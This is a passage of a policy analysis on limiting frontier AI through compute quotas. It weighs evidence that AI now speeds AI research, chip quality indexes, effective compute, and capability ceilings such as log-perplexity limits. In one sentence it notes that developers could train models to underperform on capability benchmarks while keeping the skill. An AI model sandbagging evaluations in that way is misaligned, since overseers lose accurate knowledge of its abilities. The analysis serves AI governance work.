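Most estimates of how fast training methods improve come from years when people did nearly all the research. AI systems now write code and run experiments at the leading companies, so methods may be improving faster than those estimates imply. If research runs s times as fast, the yearly drift factor rises from g to g^s, and a quota's worth doubles in 1/s of the time.

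### How much faster is AI research going?

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 key staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's AI R&D is moving about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes around 80% of the current acceleration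 to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would show other developers how to go faster. METR also says its figure may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

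The other signs of a large speed-up come from Anthropic. In September it reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February, but its own models did the rating. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers those polls very weak evidence.

Controlled trials have found much smaller effects, but they are out of date. In METR's first trial, experienced programmers took about 20% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that the results of a larger follow-up were unreliable, mainly because many programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x from METR's work but agrees that this is probably too low. It assumes a 2x speed-up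 for coding.

Forecasters were also surprised. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of models.) Someone looking only at released models can still argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5x in September and later 1.7x, and it reached 1.9x only when recent unreleased models were included. Reviewers who tested only public models would therefore notice an acceleration late.

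It is less clear that the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how much each gain in capability helps research, and their estimate was still below the level at which progress would accelerate without more staff or compute. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and says compute may also become a tighter limit. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the study and isn't confident.

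METR also studied a company without a quota. AI agents run on the same kinds of chips as experiments, so a quota on all compute would limit how many agents a party could run.

### Why a quota would loosen faster than the headline figure

If overall progress becomes twice as fast while compute keeps growing at its old rate, training methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that methods have to supply all of the extra progress in that case.

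Suppose training compute grew 4x a year and training efficiency 6x, so that effective compute grew 24x. At twice the pace, effective compute would grow 24² = 576x a year. Compute would still supply only 4x, so methods would have to supply 144x, or about 6^2.8. The s that matters for a quota in total FLOP is therefore 2.8, not 2. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens this to between 2 and 3 because METR's figure is uncertain and AI may not account for all of it.

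Researchers' work must have sped up even more, because they also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor has to become four to nine times as productive to make methods improve two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10x because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. That is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report, although agreement between a simple model and an informal poll isn't strong evidence for either. Because ideas get harder to find, AI would also have to help more and more just to keep progress at its present pace.

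The table shows what different values of s do to a quota.

| Research speed-up s | Time to double at g = 3 | Time to double at g = 6 | Growth in a year at g = 3 | Growth in a year at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 3x | 6x |
| 2 | 3.8 months | 2.3 months | 9x | 36x |
| 3 | 2.5 months | 1.5 months | 27x | 216x |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 4 weeks | 243x | 7,776x |
| 10 | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | About 59,000x | About 60 million x |

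Nobody has observed an s of 5 or 10 for training methods, and such a pace might not last a year. But a six-month review becomes too slow at a much lower s. At g = 3, an s of about 1.3 is enough for the quota to double in worth before the review ends. At g = 6, the quota doubles in worth before then even without any speed-up.

### Why more frequent reviews stop working

If a change takes four months to decide and announce, the parties can keep drift below 2x only if s is under 1.9 when g = 3, or under 1.2 when g = 6. Anthropic's methods are probably past both limits already. Accepting tenfold drift raises the limits to 6.3 and 3.9, but the quota would then allow ten times what the parties had agreed.

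Measuring the pace also takes time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with more access than inspectors from a rival state are likely to get, and its estimate ranged from 1.3x to 3x. During those weeks, a fixed quota would have loosened by 1.6x if g = 3 and s = 2, or by 3.2x if g = 6 and s = 3.

The value of s may also change between reviews. Suppose s is 2 when the parties meet and grows exponentially to 4 over the next year. At g = 3, they would plan for 9x drift but get about 24x, so their quota would end the year 2.6 times as loose as intended, even though they measured the pace correctly when they met.

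If one review is as much of a burden as a year under a quota twice as loose as the parties wanted, as in the earlier example, the best interval at s = 10 would be about three and a half months at g = 3 and two and a half at g = 6. Between reviews, the quota would go from about a fifth or a sixth of its intended worth to five or six times that worth, so even the best schedule would do a poor job of keeping it near the intended level.

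Frequent cuts would also soon make the quota too small to enforce. At g = 3 and s = 3, the parties would have to cut a quota of 10^25 FLOP to about 3.7 x 10^23 within a year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves 16 H100s unmonitored, and anyone with that many could exceed the new quota within a year.

### Adjusting the quota without a meeting

The parties could agree in advance on a formula that changes the quota every month, so no government would have to vote for a cut. If g = 6, the formula would cut the quota by 26% a month at s = 2 and by 36% at s = 3. Technical staff would only have to supply a measurement, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed log-perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts text).

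A formula that cut the quota automatically would depend on accurate data, and a party that hid its best models would keep the quota looser for everyone. Anthropic invited METR in and still removed most of the key evidence for commercial reasons. A state that considered its AI program a national security matter would reveal less. The formula would also keep cutting the quota after it had become too small to enforce.

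A standing technical body, unlike a formula, could use judgment. If it used the draft treaty's thirty-day emergency procedure for every change, the parties could hold drift under 2x until s reached about 7.7 at g = 3, or 4.7 at g = 6. But both the United States and China would still have to approve each change. A body that could make changes permanent would be faster, but each government would have to let foreign officials shrink its AI program without its consent.

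The parties could also agree on an automatic halt. If research passed a certain pace, they would stop training more capable models, and stop using new ones for research, until they had set new quotas. The delay would then do less harm, because progress would slow or stop while they negotiated. But a false alarm would leave expensive chips without their most valuable use.

Anthropic's internal safety policy contains a threshold of this kind. According to Cotra, it is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. The index figure of 1.9x would fall just short of a strict 2x limit, but its confidence interval includes values above and below 2x, so the parties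 would have to decide in advance how much certainty a halt requires.

They would also need the evidence quickly. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but they think those models may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. With s = 2, a quota would have loosened two- to threefold in that time. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

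### A waiting period for new models

Limits on the pace of research would give reviewers more time. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

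Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei may lengthen it over time. The company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend).

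Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, about one every month or two. If it had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each model for research, it would often finish training a newer one before the wait ended, and its researchers would usually be working with an older model. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a company could complete at most four to six rounds of this a year under that rule. Under the 14-day rule it could complete as many as 26, which would hardly limit a company that trains a model every month or two.

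The wait limits how quickly s can rise but doesn't lower its present level. Older models would keep helping with research, and a fixed quota would still loosen by 1.4x to 3.8x during a single wait, depending on g, s and its length. The wait would give reviewers two or three months to test a model before it affected research, which is useful but less than the four months a revision might take.

The industry's objections were mostly about who would be in charge. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could hold AI back. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam adds that rules suited to companies that can afford many lawyers would let incumbents write the rules and shut out everyone else. The complaint about officials is fair, since an agency that can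 extend a wait could do so for political reasons. His complaint about incumbents is weaker, because a rule on frontier models applies to the leading companies and not to smaller ones.

Enforcement is the harder problem. To check that nobody used a new model for research, inspectors would need to see what a company's employees and AI agents were doing. The blogger thezvi doubts that such rules would be effective, arguing that companies could game the risk reports Amodei also wants and that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with California's law and another for its own use. Companies have promised to let evaluators in, but the evaluators aren't getting everything an employee would. Amodei's principles also don't settle what counts as advancing the frontier, and a company might try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

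A law passed by Congress would not bind Chinese companies. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. He calls even six weeks "very substantial" in such a race (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). An agreement on quotas could bind both countries to the waiting period, but it would then depend on inspections inside Chinese laboratories as well.

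### Limiting the share of compute that goes to research

Dean and Larsen would instead limit the compute available for research. Starting in January 2027, AI companies could use no more than 15% of their compute to make models more capable. They could use the rest to serve customers, study safety or monitor for misuse. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year.

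Cotra's simple model gives a rough idea of how a cap on research compute would affect s. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research takes 66% of a company's compute, so a 15% cap would cut research compute 4.4-fold. If labor and experiment compute matter equally and the cut affects only experiments, methods would improve about 2.1 times more slowly. But the cap also covers the AI agents that do the research, and if they did all the work, methods would improve 4.4 times more slowly. A company whose methods were improving two to three times as fast as before automation would then improve them at between about half and 1.4 times the old pace.

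Companies would disclose how they used their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classed as something other than capability research. An outside auditor would verify each disclosure. Reviewers would get new data far more often than any treaty conference could meet. The logs would also record which model each internal job used, which would let auditors check compliance with a waiting period.

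The plan depends on distinguishing capability research from other work. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also improves safety, but concede that a precise definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases. They worry most about companies that misclassify research or run it on compute outside their own records, since neither would require an outright lie. They suggest putting the disclosures in documents where false statements carry legal liability, such as financial reports.

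Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any of its details. They think a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty. The cap would not work for much longer than a year, because after about 19 months a company whose total compute grew 2.5x a year could do as much capability research as it did before the cap.

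Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want to shift resources away from the riskiest research, but only after automated research crosses a threshold that makes severe risks likely. They aren't sure how much automation will speed up progress, or whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, especially if governments design the rules badly. They also say that any intervention should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries, which a voluntary cap would do if only some companies adopted it. But waiting for a threshold means relying on measurements, which came 16 weeks late in Anthropic's case. Fist and colleagues accept that their approach will be impossible without preparation now, and their recommendations start with more transparency from the companies.

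A compute quota would correct the main weakness in Dean and Larsen's plan, which is that a party could do more capability research under the 15% cap by buying more chips. If a party's total were fixed at 10^25 FLOP a year, the cap would hold capability research to 1.5 x 10^24 FLOP. The cap would also slow research, which would allow more time between reviews of the quota. Inspectors would have to check what the compute was for as well as how much a party used, and a government would find it easier to disguise research than to hide a data center.

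## Can compute be adjusted for quality, as price statistics adjust for better computers?

The parties would have less to vote on at each review if the quota's unit adjusted automatically as chips and training methods improved. Government statisticians have a similar problem with computer prices, which are hard to compare across years without accounting for improvements in the machines. American agencies have worked on this since the 1980s, and negotiators could borrow their methods.

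### How statisticians price a better computer

If a new computer costs $1,000, the same as last year's model, but is twice as fast, the price of computing has halved. To record that fall, statisticians have to separate the change in price from the change in quality.

With the matched-model method, statisticians don't have to judge quality. They compare each model's price only with the price of the same model in the previous period, then average the changes. This works if sellers cut the prices of old models when better ones come out, because the cuts reflect how much better the new ones are. If sellers leave old prices alone until they withdraw the models, the index stays flat however good the replacements are. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives the example of Intel, the dominant maker of processors for personal computers, which in 2017 replaced its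 i5-6400 with the faster i5-7400 at the same price, $182. A strict matched-model index would show no change.

The hedonic method estimates what buyers pay for each characteristic of a product. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* (2011) names the economist Zvi Griliches as one of its pioneers. Statisticians collect the prices and characteristics of many models and fit an equation such as this one for chips:

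ln P = a + b₁ ln S + b₂ ln M + dY + u

P is the price, S the speed and M the memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can read its memory. Y is 0 for chips sold in the first year and 1 for chips sold in the second, and u is the variation in price that the other terms don't account for. If b₁ is 0.7, a chip that is 1% faster costs about 0.7% more. The coefficient d measures the change in price for a chip of constant quality. If d is -0.47, that price has fallen by 37.5%, because exp(-0.47) is 0.625.

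In the mid-1980s, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, adopted a hedonic index for computers that it had developed with IBM. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the Producer Price Index, was testing its own computer indexes by 1989.

### An example with AI chips

Suppose three AI chips are on sale. The figures are invented, and speed and bandwidth are multiples of chip A's.

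| Chip | Speed | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | $20,000 |
| B | 1 | 2 | $25,000 |
| C | 2 | 2 | $40,000 |

B differs from A only in having twice the bandwidth, and it costs 1.25 times as much, so b₂ is ln 1.25 / ln 2 = 0.32. C differs from B only in having twice the speed, and it costs 1.6 times as much, so b₁ is ln 1.6 / ln 2 = 0.68. The quality of any chip, measured in chip As, is then:

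q = S^0.68 × M^0.32

That makes A worth 1 unit, B 1.25 and C 2. With only three chips the equation fits perfectly, so each chip's quality is just its relative price. A real regression has many more chips than characteristics and finds the weights that fit best.

The next year a company introduces chip D, with four times A's speed and twice its bandwidth, for $40,000. Its quality is 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 3.2 units. A unit of quality cost $20,000 in chip C and costs $12,500 in chip D, a fall of 37.5%. If A, B and C still sell at their old prices, a matched-model index shows no change.

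A quota of 10,000 quality-adjusted units would let a party own 10,000 of chip A, 8,000 of B, 5,000 of C or 3,125 of D. A quota of 10,000 chips would allow 10,000 Ds, or 32,000 units. If the quota counted only speed, as H100-equivalents do, the party could own 2,500 Ds or 10,000 Bs, and the Bs' extra bandwidth would not count toward the quota.

### The dispute over Intel's prices

Economists have disagreed widely about how fast quality improves, even for ordinary processors with published prices. The best-documented case began when Intel changed how it priced old chips. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) found that Intel cut the price of every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release, but did so for only about 20% of those it introduced from 2010 to 2012. The official matched-model index fell 48% a year from 2000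 to 2004 but only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013, even though the performance of new processors kept rising by about 29% a year.

Byrne and colleagues instead ran a hedonic regression. They measured quality by scores on SPEC, a standard set of test programs, rather than by technical specifications, because buyers care about what a chip can do and not how it does it. They used only each chip's first four quarterly prices, since Intel might have been secretly discounting older chips or selling very few of them. Their price index fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013.

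Economists at the BLS reproduced this result, finding a fall of 45% a year, and then showed how much it depended on the choice of performance score. The score measured how fast a chip finishes one task, which undervalues extra processor cores. Three Intel chips scored between 71 and 73 on it but cost $117, $339 and $999. The most expensive could do about 2.5 times as much work as the cheapest when both ran many tasks at once. With a many-task score, the estimated fall shrank to 30% a year, although Byrne and colleagues had reported that switching scores made little difference to their estimate. With nine performance scores and technical characteristics together, the fall was 9% a year. Across all 512 possible combinations of the nine, the average fall was 14% a year, and no other combination showed a fall as steep as 45%.

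The table converts these estimates into the gain in quality per dollar between 2009 and 2013.

| Method | Price fall per year | Quality per dollar after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Official matched-model index | 6% | 1.3x |
| Hedonic, nine characteristics | 9% | 1.4x |
| Hedonic, many-task score only | 30% | 4x |
| Hedonic, single-task score only (Byrne and colleagues) | 42% | 9x |

The truth was probably nearer the lower end, because the regressions with more characteristics explained prices much better. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* reports a puzzle that Byrne and colleagues acknowledged. If processors had become so much cheaper, the computers built around them should have too, but the official price index for computers was falling slowly. They suspected that this index was also wrong. Still, the BLS economists agreed that the official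 processor index had understated the fall. By their method, processor prices fell 39% in total between January 2009 and March 2015, compared with 31% in the official index.

The correction took about eight years. Intel's prices had become sticky by the mid-2000s, and the official index started to diverge noticeably in 2010. Byrne and colleagues published the first version of their paper in April 2015, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) switched to a hedonic method with the data for January 2018 (*PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes*, 2018). Byrne welcomed the change as an "admirable effort" on a "very thorny measurement problem" (*Discussion of "A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors"*, 2017). The BLS had to adjust the method again in January 2024, adding a correction for statistical bias (*PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment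 for Microprocessors*).

The new method is also imprecise. The first estimate, based on 81 observations, was that prices had risen 0.7% in a quarter, but its standard error implies that the true change could have been anything from a fall of 11% to a rise of 13%. The BLS re-estimates the equation every quarter and may choose different characteristics each time. Adams and Sawyer found that, in late 2017, a higher performance score was associated with a slightly lower price after allowing for cores, speed and other features. This does little harm in a price index, because the statisticians need only d, the estimated price change. But a quota would use the weights, and a negative weight on performance would make a better chip count for less. The weights would be even less reliable for AI chips, because far fewer of them are on sale than desktop processors.

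### Why a quota is harder than a price index

Byrne and colleagues calculated that replacing the official index with theirs would barely change real GDP growth, because most processors go into other products and don't count toward GDP directly. But an error in the index would directly change how much performance a quota allows. Suppose the parties had capped spending on processors in 2009 and cut the cap each year in line with the official index, so that it would always buy the same performance. If Byrne and colleagues were right, the allowed spending would have bought seven times the intended performance by 2013. If the parties had instead assumed prices were falling 42% a year when the true rate was 9%, it would have bought a sixth of the intended performance.

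Statisticians can also publish a corrected figure years later. Parties who discover that a quota was too loose could subtract the excess from the next year's allowance, but anyone who had used the excess to train a dangerous model would still have it.

#### Prices in a capped market

Hedonic weights rely on buyers paying more for better chips, but prices also reflect market power. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's profit margins on processors had shrunk substantially, so part of the price fall of the 1990s may not have come from better technology. The problem is worse for AI chips, because Nvidia dominates the market and Google doesn't sell most of its chips at a list price.

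A quota would also distort chip prices. Suppose it counts only speed, so that chips A and B use one unit each and C uses two. Suppose also that a party at its limit would pay $10,000 for one more unit. Buyers would then offer $10,000 less for A and B and $20,000 less for C. If sellers accepted, the three chips would cost $10,000, $15,000 and $20,000. Doubling the bandwidth would now raise the price by half instead of a quarter, and doubling the speed would raise it by a third instead of 60%. A new regression would put chip D at 2.7 units instead of 3.2, so a quota of 10,000 units would allow 3,750 of them instead of 3,125, although no chip had changed. The distortion would disappear if the quota already weighted speed and bandwidth as buyers do, but the parties would need undistorted prices to know whether it did.

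#### Who chooses the weights

The maker of chip B could get the same result by raising the chip's price from $25,000 to $30,000. A government that wanted more D chips and had influence over that company would have a reason to ask for the increase.

Weights would matter even more between countries with different chips. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about 15% of the speed of Nvidia's B300 but half its memory bandwidth. A quota equal to 10,000 B300s would let China own 67,500 950DTs if only speed counted, about 45,600 with the original weights from the example, and about 33,100 with the distorted ones. Each delegation would propose a regression that favored its own chips, and the Intel dispute suggests that it could find one honestly. The 512 combinations gave results from a 45% yearly fall in prices to a rise of about 7%.

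#### Value and danger

Buyers also pay for features that don't affect how capable an AI a chip can train. A chip that does the same work with less electricity saves its owner money, so it may sell for more. A hedonic index would rate that chip as better and count its use more heavily against the quota, which would penalize efficient chips without improving safety.

Instead of using prices, inspectors could time a standard set of AI programs on each chip, much as Byrne and colleagues preferred test scores to specifications. This would stop companies from shifting the weights through prices, but the parties would still have to agree on the programs. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered adding memory speed and the connections between chips to the measures that trigger their proposed limit, but judged them too complex and variable for that purpose and kept them for secondary checks.

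Even a perfect index of chip quality would correct only about a fifth of the drift in a quota that counts chips, the share caused by better hardware. The EU's AI Act lists hardware efficiency as a reason to update its threshold, but Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, suspect this reflects a misunderstanding. Cheaper operations let more developers cross the threshold but don't make the resulting models riskier.

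### Effective compute as a legal unit

Training methods have no market price. Companies don't sell them separately, and they keep the best ones secret, so a regression on prices can't reveal their value. To adjust for them, the parties would need a direct estimate of training efficiency. A quota in effective compute would use this formula:

E = F × A

Effective compute is physical compute, in FLOP, multiplied by A, the gain in training efficiency since a base date. A party with a quota of Q effective FLOP may perform Q / A physical FLOP. If Q is 10^25 and A is 6, the party may perform about 1.7 x 10^24. As methods improve, the physical limit falls without a vote to lower it.

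Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute, and they suggest that a standardized version, based on a basket of benchmarks, could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Companies can already use effective compute internally, for example to decide when a model in training needs another round of safety tests. But Heim and Koessler recommend against using it in regulation for now, partly because of problems with measuring it.

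Regulators can calculate effective compute only after choosing a measure of performance. Log-perplexity changes smoothly and is fairly easy to measure, but it may be a poor guide to what a model can do in the world. Benchmarks of practical skills are more closely related to the danger, but scores can jump suddenly, and developers can train a model to do badly on them while keeping the skill. Regulators must also decide when to measure. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A model's effective compute could therefore differ by that factor depending on whether inspectors tested it before or after those improvements.

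They also object that nobody can know a model's effective compute before training it, and that checking it may require access to company secrets. These objections are strongest if inspectors calculate A separately for each model. The parties could instead publish one value of A each year for everyone, based on public evidence. A developer could then work out its limit in advance. But a single value would treat every party's methods as equally good, leaving those with better methods ahead.

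An automatic adjustment based on A alone could also lower the threshold too much. Heim and Koessler point out that, to keep risk constant, a threshold needs to fall at most as fast as training efficiency improves. If defenses against AI-enabled attacks improve, society can tolerate more capable models, and the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise.

Their paper proposes that regulators use thresholds as a first filter, followed by closer tests. A wrong value of A would then mostly lead regulators to test too many or too few models, whereas in a quota it would change how much computing a country may do.

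#### How the uncertainty carries over

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows how large that error could be, because its result depends heavily on which of three Llama families Ho and colleagues used to calibrate it. The table shows what each family would imply for a quota of 10^25 effective FLOP a year. About 320 H100s running at half their peak speed would use up the original quota in a year.

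| Calibrated on | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) | Physical FLOP allowed after one year | After two years | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4x (1x to 10x) | 2.5 x 10^24 | 6.3 x 10^23 | 20 |
| Llama | 5x (2x to 10x) | 2.0 x 10^24 | 4.0 x 10^23 | 13 |
| Average of all three | 6x | 1.7 x 10^24 | 2.8 x 10^23 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 20x (7x to 50x) | 5.0 x 10^23 | 2.5 x 10^22 | Less than 1 |

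After two years, the choice of family changes the quota by a factor of 25, whereas the distorted prices in the chip example changed it by a fifth. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result less than the others, but they kept it because they had no strong reason to leave it out. Negotiators would have no strong reason either, though some of them would want to leave it out.

Yearly measurement would help less than it seems to, because reviewers would still have to convert each year's gain in capability into FLOP. If they got the conversion wrong, they would repeat the mistake at every review, and the errors would compound as they do in the table. They could check the conversion by training the same model at several sizes with current methods. To cover the best methods, though, they would need the leading companies to share them or run the tests themselves.

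## Should limits be set on measured capability instead of compute?

The parties to a quota would limit compute only because they want to limit what AI systems can do. They could instead limit capability directly by agreeing that nobody may build a model that scores above a certain level on an agreed set of tests.

### Why a capability limit would not drift

Suppose the parties set a ceiling of 175 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Better chips and training methods would let developers reach 175 with less compute each year, but the drift factor g would no longer matter because the ceiling would not be set in compute. The parties would need to revise it only if they changed their minds about what was dangerous, for example because defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks had improved.

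A ceiling on capability would also let the parties skip the least certain step in adjusting compute quotas, which is converting a gain in capability into a saving in compute. They would not need to know k, the number that sets how much capability rises with compute.

A limit on measured capability would also cover gains that a limit on training compute misses, such as those from longer reasoning or distillation from another company's model. Inspectors would not have to work out which country has the better training methods, because the limit would apply however a developer reached it.

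### A safety gate run by an agency

Under the fifth principle of the legislation Amodei proposed on 30 November, an authority could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without meeting matching safety and security standards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). None of the five principles, as Mynavi News describes them, caps compute. Government agencies or licensed outside firms would test the models (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026)).

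This is a checkpoint more than a cap, because a company that met the standards could carry on to the next level. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, replied that slowing down was not enough (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Their bill would set a cap, though someone would still have to decide which models exceeded it.

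Anthropic still includes a compute threshold in the framework it published earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants officials to review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability, because it expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall.

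A capability threshold can also be based on a model's effects instead of its test scores. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes setting the threshold at AI that could triple the pace of a laboratory's software progress. A laboratory that saw warning signs would have to pause unless it had protective measures in place. If Cotra is right that Anthropic's methods now improve two to three times as fast as before, the company is already close to the threshold, but nobody can measure the speed-up precisely enough to tell whether the company has crossed it.

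### A limit on prediction error

OpenAI has suggested a more exact measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that companies should agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. Testers give a model text or code that it has not seen in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

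L = -(1/n) (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ)

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, L, is 0.77. A perfect predictor would score 0.

OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own code. The table shows the scores Pachocki gives. The probability column converts each score, assuming natural logarithms, into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct token.

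| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model used on open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing questions |
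| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further leaps in ability between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). He wants developers to commit to stopping at an agreed score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning. Each later limit would have its own milestone. He has not proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

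A limit on measured capability would not loosen when developers found ways to reach the same score with less compute. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for a large part of the acceleration in AI research. Cotra, also at METR, called it a natural metric to build limits around. Both reactions appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

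No other developer is known to have agreed to the proposal. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no mention of another developer agreeing in the post or in early coverage, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no other laboratory's scores are available. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic to publish its scores or explain its objections. He says Anthropic prefers capability tests but has not named a specific alternative.

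#### Scores from different laboratories

Mint's *Explained* describes four weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges. One is that laboratories train on different mixtures of data and test on different samples, an objection Microsoft's AI chief also made.

Models also divide text into tokens differently. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing a model's vocabulary size is enough to change its score. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 76. The model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.76, and the one that splits it into 90 scores 0.84. This difference is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this error, but not the differences in data.

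Testers from different countries would also need a shared sample that no party had trained on, and OpenAI's own code would not qualify. Whoever held the sample could leak it. Mowshowitz suggests that comparing each company's models with its own earlier ones would be enough at first. That would show which companies were speeding up, but it could not support a common limit.

#### Gains from reasoning

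Log-perplexity also doesn't measure anything that happens after pre-training. Letting a model reason at length makes it far more capable without lowering its score. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. If the industry had agreed in 2023 on a limit just beyond GPT-4's score, that limit would probably have permitted GPT-5.2 and most of the progress in between.

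Pre-training has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the same limit would bind now. However, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

#### What a given score means

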